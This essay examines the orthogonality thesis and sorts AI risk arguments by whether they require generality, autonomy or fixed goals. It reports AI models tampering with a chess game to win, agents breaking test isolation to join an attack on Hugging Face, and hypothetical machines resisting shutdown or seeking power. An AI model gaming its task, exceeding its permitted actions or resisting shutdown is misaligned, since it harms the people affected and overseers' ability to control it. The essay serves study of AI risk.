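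Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They argue that once an AI can widen its view of a problem as the general does, its intelligence is no longer merely instrumental, and that it would be arbitrary to assume it can't also reconsider its own goal.

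They illustrate this with "AlphaGo+++", an imaginary and vastly improved version of DeepMind's Go program. In the standard picture, they say, the following thoughts are accessible to it:

- It can win by bribing its opponent with money from a bank robbery.
- It can't win if someone turns it off.
- The more it dominates the world, the better its chances.
- It should kill all humans, because that would improve its chances of winning.

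These thoughts are supposed to be inaccessible:

- Winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery.
- It is responsible for its actions.
- World domination would involve suppressing others, and perhaps suffering and violated rights.
- Killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal.
- Keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal.
- Stabbing its opponent would hurt her, so it should avoid that, other things being equal.
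- Some things are more important than winning at Go.
- Consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones.
- Some goals are better than others.
- More overall utility is better than less.

The second list mixes different kinds of thought. AlphaGo+++ would have to know that domination causes suffering, because people who suffer resist. It would also have a practical reason to prefer consistent goals, because an agent with inconsistent goals keeps undoing its own work. The other items are mostly claims about what matters, and it is less obvious that a brilliant Go player would accept them.

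Müller and Cannon consider two ways to rescue the argument. One is relativism, the view that no goal is better than any other. If that is true, a system can't discover a better goal by reflecting, so a generally intelligent system could have any goal. Müller and Cannon reply that people who warn about AI rarely state or defend this assumption, and that under relativism extinction would be a "risk" only according to some people's ethics.

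The other is that an AI might see what is right without being motivated to do it. They doubt that moral insight can exist without moral motivation, and they ask whether an AI without motivation would be dangerous. The second doubt is misplaced, because a machine with no moral motivation could still be strongly motivated to make paperclips.

They accept in closing that they could be wrong or that a better argument might exist. They also think purely instrumental AI could still do very serious damage if people design or use it badly.

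### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström answered them within months. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that the standard argument needs only instrumental intelligence. He starts from four possibilities that Müller and Cannon had listed and rejected:

| What a superintelligence might be like | Häggström's answer |
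|---|---|
| It can't reflect on its goals | This contradicts the definition of superintelligence |
| It can reflect on them but doesn't | It would often reflect on instrumental goals; how often it would reflect on final ones is an open question |
| It reflects on its final goal but never revises it | This is roughly right, apart from some special cases |
| It revises its goal but doesn't act on the new one | This contradicts what we mean by an AI's goal, which is whatever it acts to achieve |

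Most of his case rests on the third row. To evaluate whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, the paperclip machine needs some standard for comparing the two. It is still a paperclip maximizer when it makes the comparison, so it chooses whichever goal would lead to more paperclips. If keeping its goal would produce a billion and switching would produce a million, it keeps its goal. Bostrom calls this tendency "goal-content integrity" and counts it among the instrumental goals that almost any intelligent agent would have.

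The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't move beyond its goal of making paperclips and recognize that ecosystems are worth more. Häggström answered that a machine that did this was never a paperclip maximizer. Its goal must have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal, then pursue that".

This answer is nearly true by definition, and Häggström later admits that it is somewhat circular. It assumes that an intelligent agent can have a stable final goal, which is part of what Müller and Cannon dispute. But it does show that there is no contradiction in the idea of a machine that judges every option, including the option of changing its goal, by its effect on the number of paperclips.

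Häggström then turns to AlphaGo+++ and distinguishes two meanings of "accessible". A thought is *weakly* accessible if the machine can consider whether it is true, and *strongly* accessible if the machine can also conclude that it is. All the thoughts on Müller and Cannon's second list are weakly accessible to a superintelligence, since they are accessible to us.

Strong accessibility is different, because more intelligence makes false beliefs less accessible. A more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. So we need to know whether "killing all humans has negative utility" is true, which depends on what "negative utility" means. If it means winning fewer games of Go, the sentence is false when killing everyone leaves the number of wins unchanged, and AlphaGo+++ rightly rejects it. If it means more violations of the Ten Commandments, AlphaGo+++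 can recognize that the sentence is true but has no reason to act on it.

All of this reasoning serves the machine's goal, so Häggström counts it as instrumental. He says he would struggle to name any aspect of intelligence that could not serve some goal. That seems right, and it also applies to skill at ethics, which helps in predicting and persuading people.

Müller and Cannon's point about frames is still partly right despite this reply. A program that can think only about a Go board has instrumental intelligence, but far too little breadth to do what the standard argument describes. But it doesn't follow that a machine able to reconsider its means must also reconsider its end. The general in their own example gives up a battle to win the war without asking whether the war is worth winning. She could ask, but she can be a superb general without doing so.

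They are also right that human beings change their final goals. Bostrom's example is people who decide to have a child, knowing that they will come to love it for its own sake even if they don't much like children now. Häggström suggests that our flexibility comes partly from confusion about what we want. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. Dung's suggestion is doubtful, since hunger strikers refuse food for something they value more. But even if human goals are as changeable as they seem, this doesn't show that every kind of general intelligence must have changeable goals.

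### When a maximizer would change its goal

A machine that judges every choice by its effect on paperclips might still give up paperclips as its goal. In Häggström's example, a more powerful AI captures such a machine, reads its source code and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal instead. If the machine refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If the machine obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden.

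The machine rewrites its goal because obeying leads to more paperclips. Häggström notes that this reasoning holds under the two classical theories of rational choice, but apparently not under functional decision theory, a newer and disputed approach developed partly with blackmail in mind.

In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) expect an AGI to change its goal mainly when the change would serve its old goal, when it cares how others treat it, and when others can at least partly see what its goal is.

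For example, suppose a steel supplier will deliver only if it trusts the paperclip machine to pay afterwards. The machine can make 100 tonnes of paperclips if it gets the steel and doesn't pay, 80 if it gets the steel and pays, and 50 without the steel. Once the steel arrives, the machine can make 20 more tonnes by not paying. A supplier who understands this won't deliver, so the machine makes 50. But if the machine visibly rewrites its goal so that breaking a promise counts as worse than losing 20 tonnes, the supplier delivers and the machine makes 80.

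A paperclip maximizer that changes its goal is no longer a pure paperclip maximizer. Miller and colleagues think a machine with no serious rivals would keep its goal, while one among a few powerful agents would modify it somewhat. Under extreme competition, nearly all the surviving agents might end up with almost the same goal, one suited to dealing with each other, in which paperclips would count for very little.

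They therefore distinguish two versions of the orthogonality thesis. Under the strong version, nearly any goal can be combined with nearly any level of intelligence in *any* environment. Under the weak version, each such combination is possible in *some* environment. Their examples count against only the strong version. If the weak version is true, a paperclip-maximizing AGI is possible, though perhaps only in an environment where nobody can bargain with it.

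These cases would not satisfy the critics who want a general intelligence to question its aims, because the machine changes its goal only to get more paperclips, never because it has decided that something else is worth more.

Miller and colleagues also discuss a machine that tampers with its own paperclip counter because that is easier than making paperclips. They conclude that we were wrong about its goal, which must always have been a high number on the counter. Häggström gave Lindenfors a similar answer. This answer may be correct in each case, but if we treat every change of direction as revealing the goal the machine already had, no behaviour could count as evidence that a final goal had changed.

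### If there are objective moral truths

Häggström leaves one way out for Müller and Cannon. A superintelligence would abandon paperclips if three things were true:

- There is an objectively correct morality (moral realism).
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what it is (which Häggström calls moral cognitivism).
- Any such agent that knows what it is will act on it (moral internalism, in a strong form).

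He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If it holds, most of his reply fails, because the machine would have a standard for judging goals that doesn't depend on its current goal. He is sceptical, but thinks we should give it some probability.

A superintelligence that followed the correct morality would not necessarily be good for us. If that morality required maximizing pleasure, the superintelligence might convert everything it could reach into whatever matter feels the most pleasure per kilogram, which is unlikely to be human brains.

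Bostrom thinks his thesis could survive even if moral truths motivate everyone who fully understands them, because an agent might plan perfectly and still be unable to understand them. This defends the thesis, which is about instrumental intelligence, but gives less support to the claim that a paperclip maximizer could be an AGI. A machine that could not understand part of ethics would lack an ability that people have, and a strict enough definition of AGI might count that against it.

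Dung's answer avoids this problem. He looks at internalism, which in its strong form claims that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right has some motivation to do it. In a 2020 survey, 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% towards internalism. If those views were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, which would make the true share smaller. Many internalists hold a weaker version, in which judgment and motivation are linked only in people who are, say, psychologically normal.

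But even strong internalism doesn't make the paperclip machine safe. A professor might write excellent books on ethics and give wise advice, yet feel no urge to behave well. Internalists don't usually deny that such a person can exist, but they say the professor isn't making genuine moral judgements and uses words like "ought" without fully meaning them. They would say the same about a superintelligence that declared killing wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, which Dung notes is "not comforting."

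Being unable to make genuine moral judgements wouldn't stop the machine from being generally intelligent, even though people can make them. It would lack a motive, but it could still answer any question about ethics as well as the best philosopher, so a test of its abilities would show no gap.

### What remains of the standard argument

In both of Müller and Cannon's premises, "intelligence" can mean broad skill at achieving goals, including skill at understanding ethics. With that meaning, the second premise holds unless the Tall Order is true or we define general intelligence to include a concern for morality. That definition would make the premise false, but a machine could then outperform people at everything and still not count as intelligent.

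The first premise, that people would not be able to control superintelligent AI, is stronger than necessary for an argument about risk, which requires only that such an AI *could* escape our control. Whether that is realistic depends on what people build and how, and neither side can settle it by analyzing the word "intelligence".

The conclusion also depends on how likely harmful goals are. If a superintelligence could have a harmful goal but almost never would, the risk might be tiny.

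### Whether training would produce such a mind

Bostrom says in a footnote that his thesis concerns what is logically possible, and doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence any particular goal would be easy in practice. Armstrong similarly separates the claim that an agent with a given goal can exist from the claim that we could build one. He thinks the main lesson for designers is that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) treats the thesis as a similarly modest claim, that intelligence and final goals have no intrinsic relationship.

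Under the orthogonality thesis, intelligence does not guarantee any particular goal, but the two may still be connected in practice. A car factory could logically produce cars with square wheels, but that possibility doesn't tell us how often it happens. Bostrom goes further than the thesis when he writes that an AI with a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to create than one with humanlike values. This is a prediction about engineering, which the thesis does not support.

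*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because the scenario assumes that intelligence and values are completely separate. In living things they developed together, since what an animal learns depends on what it needs to survive. This is good evidence about animals but weaker evidence about machines that people train in other ways, and it has no bearing on whether a single-minded machine is possible.

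The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that learning to notice what matters morally and learning to notice what matters for knowledge may depend on each other, so that removing one would damage the other. He cites the mental deficits of psychopaths as evidence. If he is right, most systems that become very intelligent may also become sensitive to moral considerations. Dung replies that being good at moral reasoning is different from having moral goals.

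Dung also offers some evidence on the other side, from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to get more of a reward. The same methods can train it to pursue almost any reward, however silly. Some game-playing programs have learned to circle endlessly, collecting points without playing the game as intended. Dung takes this to suggest that skill and goals are separate in current systems, but leaves open whether training on an arbitrary reward could produce the wide range of abilities that a superintelligence needs. A trained system's own goal also might not match the reward its developers chose.

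A comment on the essay *emergent morality in ai weakens the orthogonality thesis* argues that when programs are trained by reward, some goals lead to more capable agents than others. If developers reward a program only for beating the video game Minecraft, training fails because the program almost never gets that far. It does much better if they also reward exploring and gathering resources. The essay itself argues that any agent has to rank its options and weigh risks, which it regards as a kind of moral reasoning, but accepts that the agent's final goal can still be arbitrary.

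*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* makes the fullest case against expecting paperclip maximizers. It accepts that such a mind could exist and that intelligence doesn't bring human morality, but argues that a system that keeps improving itself would not keep such a crude goal.

One of the essay's reasons is that "paperclip" is a rough human concept. The machine would have to keep working out what counts as a paperclip as its understanding of physics changed, while rivals that valued intelligence for its own sake would not. The essay also says human history suggests that simple drives broaden as intelligence grows. For example, an urge to explore the next valley has turned into a project to map the radiation left over from the early universe.

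Translating the goal seems easy for a machine clever enough to outwit everyone, since it could surely keep a workable definition of a paperclip. Selection also requires competitors, and the essay concedes that a machine with a crude goal might win once and then eliminate its rivals, though it argues that staying in control would demand more and more intelligence. The point about human drives is stronger, but its evidence comes from a single species.

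Evidence could settle this dispute, unlike the one over definitions. The essay lists observations that would count against its view, such as increasingly capable models that keep to their literal training targets even as their understanding of the world changes, or narrowly focused agents that regularly beat ones built to seek intelligence.

Häggström credits Armstrong with a position between the orthogonality thesis and the Tall Order. Suppose an AI's goals change as it develops until they become stable. If the orthogonality thesis is right, nearly any goal could be stable, while on the Tall Order only one could. On the middle position, there might be a limited number of stable goals, each attracting the goals that start out near it. Designers then couldn't give a superintelligence just any lasting goal they liked, but its initial goal would still affect its final one.

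## Which risk arguments need generality and which do not

Warnings about AI cover more dangers than a superintelligence with a harmful final goal, and some apply even to a program that can do only one thing. We can sort the arguments by whether they require broad competence, broad reach (the ability to model and act on much of the world), a fixed goal, or autonomy (here, acting without a person approving each step).

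### Skill at AI research and the intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument for an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, in a passage quoted by Müller and Cannon. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors could do the same, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", as long as it was docile enough to tell us how to control it.

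Good's definition requires the machine to be better than people at everything, but his argument uses only its ability to design machines. A program that was very good at AI research but bad at law could start the same process. It could also design a second system that was good at law, so the breadth could come later.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) base their forecasts on this one skill. They define a "Superhuman AI Researcher" roughly as AI so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without any AI. The definition does not require ability outside research.

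But AI research is much more varied than chess. It includes writing code, running experiments, doing mathematics and deciding which ideas are worth expensive computing time. Current systems are far better at some of these tasks than at others.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. The best models of March 2025 had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

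Models do worse on tasks that depend on judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs clearly useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers can train a model by trial and error when a computer can check its answers, but this is much harder for choosing a research direction, because a choice may take years to prove right or wrong.

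OpenAI's agents also perform unevenly, by the company's own figures. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs trained models. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) stated that people still set the company's research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

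These gaps limit how much AI can speed up research. Suppose AI does 80% of the work on a 100-day project ten times as fast as people do, and people do the rest at their usual speed. The project then takes 8 + 20 = 28 days, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would take 20 days, so the work could never go more than five times as fast. To remove that limit, AI would have to do the remaining 20% too, and that part may depend on the judgement that models lack.

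So Good's argument requires competence across all of AI research. That is less than any of the main definitions of AGI require, though we don't know how much general knowledge good research judgement involves. The evidence so far can't settle this, because the systems that now speed up AI research are general language models. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that a diverse set of specialized tools could automate AI research without a general agent.

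Partial automation already seems to have a large effect. In the autumn of 2026, METR estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have been surprising. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI alone sped up progress about 1.7 times. They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the most bullish of them gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

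Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

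Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's time horizons greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. He compares the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. The figures extrapolated from METR's tests are 33 times those OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times Google's.

This is a good reason not to treat a 27-hour horizon as the ability to do any 27-hour job. It is weaker evidence against the estimate for Anthropic, which concerns the overall pace of progress, because an assistant that can work alone for only an hour at a time could still save a researcher most of the day.

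Even complete automation of AI research might not cause an explosion. Suppose the first new generation of AI takes 12 months to design, and each generation doubles the speed of research:

| How hard each generation is to design | Months needed for the first four generations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| As hard as the last | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | Progress explodes, with every later generation arriving within 24 months of the start |
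| Twice as hard as the last | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Progress is steady |
| Three times as hard as the last | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 | Progress slows down |

The pattern in the first row can't continue forever, because experiments take time and chips have physical limits. But whether progress speeds up at all depends on how quickly the problems get harder, not on whether the designer can do anything besides design.

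I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion could end well if the machine was docile, so a warning based on his argument also needs a reason to expect that the machine won't be docile.

### Omohundro's chess machine

Omohundro gives such a reason. He imagines a computer whose only goal is to play chess as well as possible. As Müller and Cannon retell it, the machine improves itself for a while, then works out that more computing power, a secure supply of electricity and its own survival would help too. It might also study its opponents' psychology to weaken their play. In the extreme case, it takes all the world's energy or kills everyone, because that is the safest way to achieve its goal.

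The general idea is *instrumental convergence*, which holds that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's example is a robot that has to fetch coffee. Even without a built-in survival instinct, it has a reason to protect itself, because it "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". The argument for fearing the paperclip machine is the same as the chess argument, but with a different goal.

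The chess machine has to represent things outside chess, including electricity, computers and people, model how they affect its games, and be able to act on them. Stockfish can't do any of this, however fast it searches. To take resources from people who object, the machine would also need a fairly wide range of skills, perhaps including persuasion and computer security.

The system's goal also has to be large enough to make the resources worth having. A goal can be narrow in subject but unlimited in amount, like winning as many chess games as possible forever. Winning today's game is just as narrow but bounded. Drexler points out that the orthogonality thesis allows nearly any goal to go with high intelligence, so it also allows highly intelligent systems with bounded goals. Not all of these goals would give a system a reason to seek power.

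Suppose a machine's only goal is to win today's game, and it has a 99% chance of doing so. Taking over more computers would guarantee the win unless somebody noticed and switched the machine off, which has a 2% chance of happening. The takeover would therefore lower its chance of winning from 99% to 98%, so it plays on normally. A machine whose goal was to win games for the next thousand years might act differently.

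A bounded goal is less reassuring if the task is nearly impossible. A machine with only a 1% chance of winning by fair play would have a strong incentive to use a trick that worked half the time.

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested something close to this. In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025), Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues told language models to beat Stockfish, a chess engine far too strong for them, and gave them access to the computer running the game. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat by tampering with the game in 37% of its games, and DeepSeek's R1 in 11%. Only o1-preview succeeded, winning about 6% of its games that way. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to cheat only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

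The models were old and did not seek electricity, and some may have considered tampering legitimate because the instruction to win did not explicitly forbid it. But the experiment clearly separates chess skill from the range of actions a system can take. Stockfish was by far the stronger player, but it could not have cheated because it can only choose moves. The language models were weak players that understood they were using a computer.

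METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) documents a bounded cybersecurity test that OpenAI gave to agents in July 2026. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 made contact and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible as set. They joined mainly to learn how the test was scored, even though they recognized that the attack was outside their assignment.

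In both cases, people had given general models a narrow job, but the models could still understand things outside that job, and the limits on what they could do failed.

### Carlsmith's three conditions

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out the conditions for this kind of danger more exactly in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He is concerned with systems that have three properties:

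- **Advanced capability:** they outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that brings significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion.
- **Agentic planning:** they make and carry out plans to achieve objectives, using models of the world.
- **Strategic awareness:** those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would happen if the system gained or kept power over people and its surroundings.

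Carlsmith requires superiority at only some powerful tasks, so a system could meet that condition without being an AGI. It might be superhuman at persuasion and computer security but unable to write a decent novel or understand a film. But he also requires strategic awareness, which depends on a model of people, institutions and the system's own situation, so a system that is narrow in reach can't have it.

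Stockfish plans its moves, but skill at chess brings no power, and the program has no information about anything outside the game. AlphaFold is superhuman at an important scientific task, but it doesn't make plans. A language model that only answers questions may contain a great deal of information about how people gain power without planning to gain any itself. If someone uses it for long projects, it comes closer to meeting all three conditions.

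The systems only need to have objectives that more power would help them achieve, and to keep those objectives long enough to act on them. They can have several objectives, and these can change over time.

Carlsmith then estimates the chance that such systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Each probability assumes that everything above it in the table has happened:

| Step | Carlsmith's estimate |
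|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build systems with all three properties | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that will | 40% |
| Some of the systems in use do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
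| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| **All six** | **about 5%** |

He later raised the total to more than 10%. The individual figures are personal judgements, and several predate most of what we know about language models. The list is still useful because it shows which estimates depend on the disagreement about generality. Someone who agrees with Goldfeder and colleagues that specialized systems will win in the market should lower the 80% for incentives, because a company with excellent specialized systems has less reason to build one that understands its own strategic position.

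Carlsmith recognizes that specialists could do many jobs. But planning and strategic awareness are useful for many tasks, and he thinks they might also appear as by-products of training a sophisticated system. The chess study fits this worry, since playing chess didn't require the language models to understand the computer.

### Harm from systems with one skill

Programs with very narrow competence can also be dangerous. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes a company's program that proposes new molecules as possible medicines and is normally set to avoid toxic ones. As an exercise for a conference on chemical and biological weapons, the company changed the program's objective to reward toxicity. In less than six hours, it proposed about 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons.

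The program was good at searching for molecules, and people gave it a different target. It did not become more capable or develop goals of its own. The danger came from what Flint calls retargetability, the ease with which a small change redirects an optimizer.

The researchers did not make any of the molecules, so the toxicity of the new ones is only a prediction. An attacker would also have to manufacture a chemical, store it and use it without getting caught. In a case of misuse, the machine doesn't need general intelligence because a person supplies the planning, the understanding of the world and the harmful goal. The machine supplies one skill that the person lacks.

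Narrow systems can also cause harm that nobody intends. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a program that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care (*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, 2019). The program predicted each patient's future medical costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program underestimated Black patients' needs. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients chosen for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

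The program may have predicted costs very well, but its designers had chosen the wrong thing to predict. A more accurate program with the same target would have had the same problem.

Autonomy can make such mistakes faster. On 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company's program sold about $4.1 billion of stock futures in some 20 minutes. US regulators identified the sale as an important cause of that day's "flash crash", when share prices fell sharply and mostly recovered within the hour. Other researchers dispute how much it contributed. The program set its pace by the volume of other trading, regardless of price. As other automated traders passed the contracts back and forth, volume rose, so the program sold faster. A person placing each order would probably have noticed that something was wrong.

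Müller and Cannon reject the standard argument for extinction risk from superintelligence. They say the main issue we face is damage from badly designed or badly used instrumental AI. They think this damage might be catastrophic, and say it would make the problem of controlling AI very different.

It is harder to see how a narrow system could cause human extinction without a lot of human help, but narrow systems can still be dangerous. A program that designed only viruses would be as narrow as AlphaFold, and its danger would depend on what the viruses could do and who could obtain them.

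### Drexler's services

If some of the worst dangers come from combining broad competence, planning and reach in one system, we might avoid them by keeping these properties in separate systems. Drexler thinks we could do this without giving up the benefits of general intelligence. He argues that writers on superintelligence have pictured it as a single mind with a goal, while AI developers produce systems that perform tasks. His alternative is *comprehensive AI services*, a growing collection of systems that together could do any task people want done.

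One of these services would develop new ones. Suppose a city wants to predict landslides and no existing service can do it. A development service could gather the data, train a model and test it, and the city could then decide whether to use it. The collection of services would become more general, but no single service would have to understand everything or pursue a plan beyond its own job. Drexler equates general intelligence with this capacity to develop new capabilities.

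His proposal relies on a distinction between learning and competence. A person uses the same mind to learn to drive and to drive, but a finished AI system, like AlphaZero's chess network, can be very good at one task without being able to learn another.

The services can also have broad knowledge of the world. A translation system does better if it knows about cookery, law and football, because it translates texts about them, but its task is still only to translate. Drexler therefore wants to limit what a system tries to do and sees no need to limit what it knows.

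He expects this kind of AI to improve very quickly. If AI services do more of the work of AI research, they could produce an intelligence explosion in which no system rewrites itself and no AGI agent is in charge. By the time anyone could easily build a powerful self-modifying agent, the world would already have superintelligent services that could help control it.

Drexler lists several risks in his own proposal. Advanced services could help people build dangerous agents, empower bad actors, and make disruptive or addictive applications. He also says we need to study how to prevent a collection of services from behaving like an agent.

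The most serious objection predates his report. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argues that we can't expect AI to remain a tool, because agents have two advantages. The first is economic, because a tool has to wait for a person to read its advice and act on it, so a company that lets its AI act directly will be faster and cheaper than one that doesn't. The flash crash shows the danger of such speed, but also why traders want it.

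The second advantage is that taking actions makes a system more intelligent. An AI that chooses which examples to learn from, which experiment to run next or how long to think about a question can learn more and answer better than one that only processes what it is given. People who want only good answers would therefore have a reason to build agents. For example, o3 later did better at contest programming partly because it had learned to write and run its own checks.

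Gwern's prediction has held up well. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers now use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once. These agents run on general models, whereas Drexler expected broad abilities to come mainly from combining focused ones.

However, the two advantages don't support the same kind of agent. Choosing which calculation to do next makes a system better at its task, but doesn't give it broad reach or a long-term goal. AlphaZero chooses which positions to examine, but its search covers only the game. The economic advantage does favour agents that act in the world, but its size depends on how often someone has to make a decision. A program that makes a thousand trades a minute can't wait for a person to approve each one. If a company's directors spend one day a month on a strategic decision, handing it to AI saves them only that day.

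Drexler similarly argues that competition gives people little incentive to hand over strategic decisions. So far that seems right at OpenAI, where people still decide whether to scale, pause or release a system. But the company aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. As research gets faster, the time people spend on those decisions will become a larger share of the total time, which will increase the pressure to automate them.

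### Aguirre's triple intersection

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, reinterprets "AGI" as *autonomous* general intelligence and proposes that governments prevent the development of systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He doesn't expect the market to keep these properties separate. Systems that are strong in only one or two of them would remain legal, with stricter rules for riskier systems.

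Under this scheme, AlphaFold is highly intelligent but neither general nor autonomous. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. A language model that only answers questions can be general and intelligent without being autonomous. Aguirre thinks tools like these could provide most of what people want from AI, including new medicines and faster science, while leaving people in control. The Levels of AGI framework, by contrast, would count the language model as an AGI if it performed well enough.

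Nobody has a precise test for "high" autonomy or generality, so Aguirre also proposes limits on computing power, including a cap of 10²⁷ operations for training a model. He would make developers legally responsible for harm, most strictly when a system has all three properties.

A cap on training computation is easier to enforce than a definition of AGI, but it doesn't measure generality. It would block an enormous model that could only forecast the weather. It would also weaken as training methods improved. If they became three times as efficient every year, developers could match a 10²⁷-operation model with 10²⁶ operations after about two years, so governments would have to keep lowering the limit.

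The hardest problem for the proposal is that autonomy is easy to add. Making a model general and intelligent takes a huge training run, but a fairly short program can then make it autonomous by giving it a goal, letting it use a computer and repeatedly prompting it for the next step. If the model is legal and widely available, someone may need only a few days to build the combination that Aguirre wants to prevent. Strict liability would discourage established companies from doing this, but not an anonymous user with a copy of the model.

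A developer could make the step harder by keeping the model on its own computers and monitoring how customers use it. It could also avoid training the model for long tasks, since a model that loses track after an hour won't become a capable agent simply by being run in a loop. These measures help, but they depend on controlling the two properties that Aguirre would permit.

A system that can do AI research, as Good's argument requires, is another difficult case. It could be autonomous and highly intelligent yet narrow enough to avoid the ban, and the systems it designed might have all three properties. The computing limits might stop it from building them, unless it found ways to train them with much less computing power.

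Aguirre's proposal is best suited to the danger that Carlsmith describes, because a system with low autonomy can't carry out its own plans to gain power. The proposal does less to prevent misuse. For example, the drug-discovery program was neither general nor autonomous, so the ban would not have covered it, though other rules could.

### What each argument requires

The table lists the minimum properties an AI system itself must have for each argument to apply. A system with more of these properties might be more dangerous.

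| Argument | Broad competence | Broad reach | Fixed goal | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good's intelligence explosion | Only across AI research | No, computers and experiments are enough | No, people could set the aims of each generation | Not at first, but waiting for people would limit the speed |
| Omohundro's chess machine, or the paperclip machine | Yes, if people resist | Yes | Yes, for as long as its plan takes | Yes |
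| Carlsmith's power-seeking systems | No, but they must excel at tasks that bring power | Yes, including an understanding of power | No, any objective that power would serve is enough | Yes |
| Misuse of a narrow system | No | No, the user acts in the world | No, the user chooses the goal | No |
| Error by a narrow system | No | No | No, a badly chosen objective is enough | No, though it can make the harm faster |
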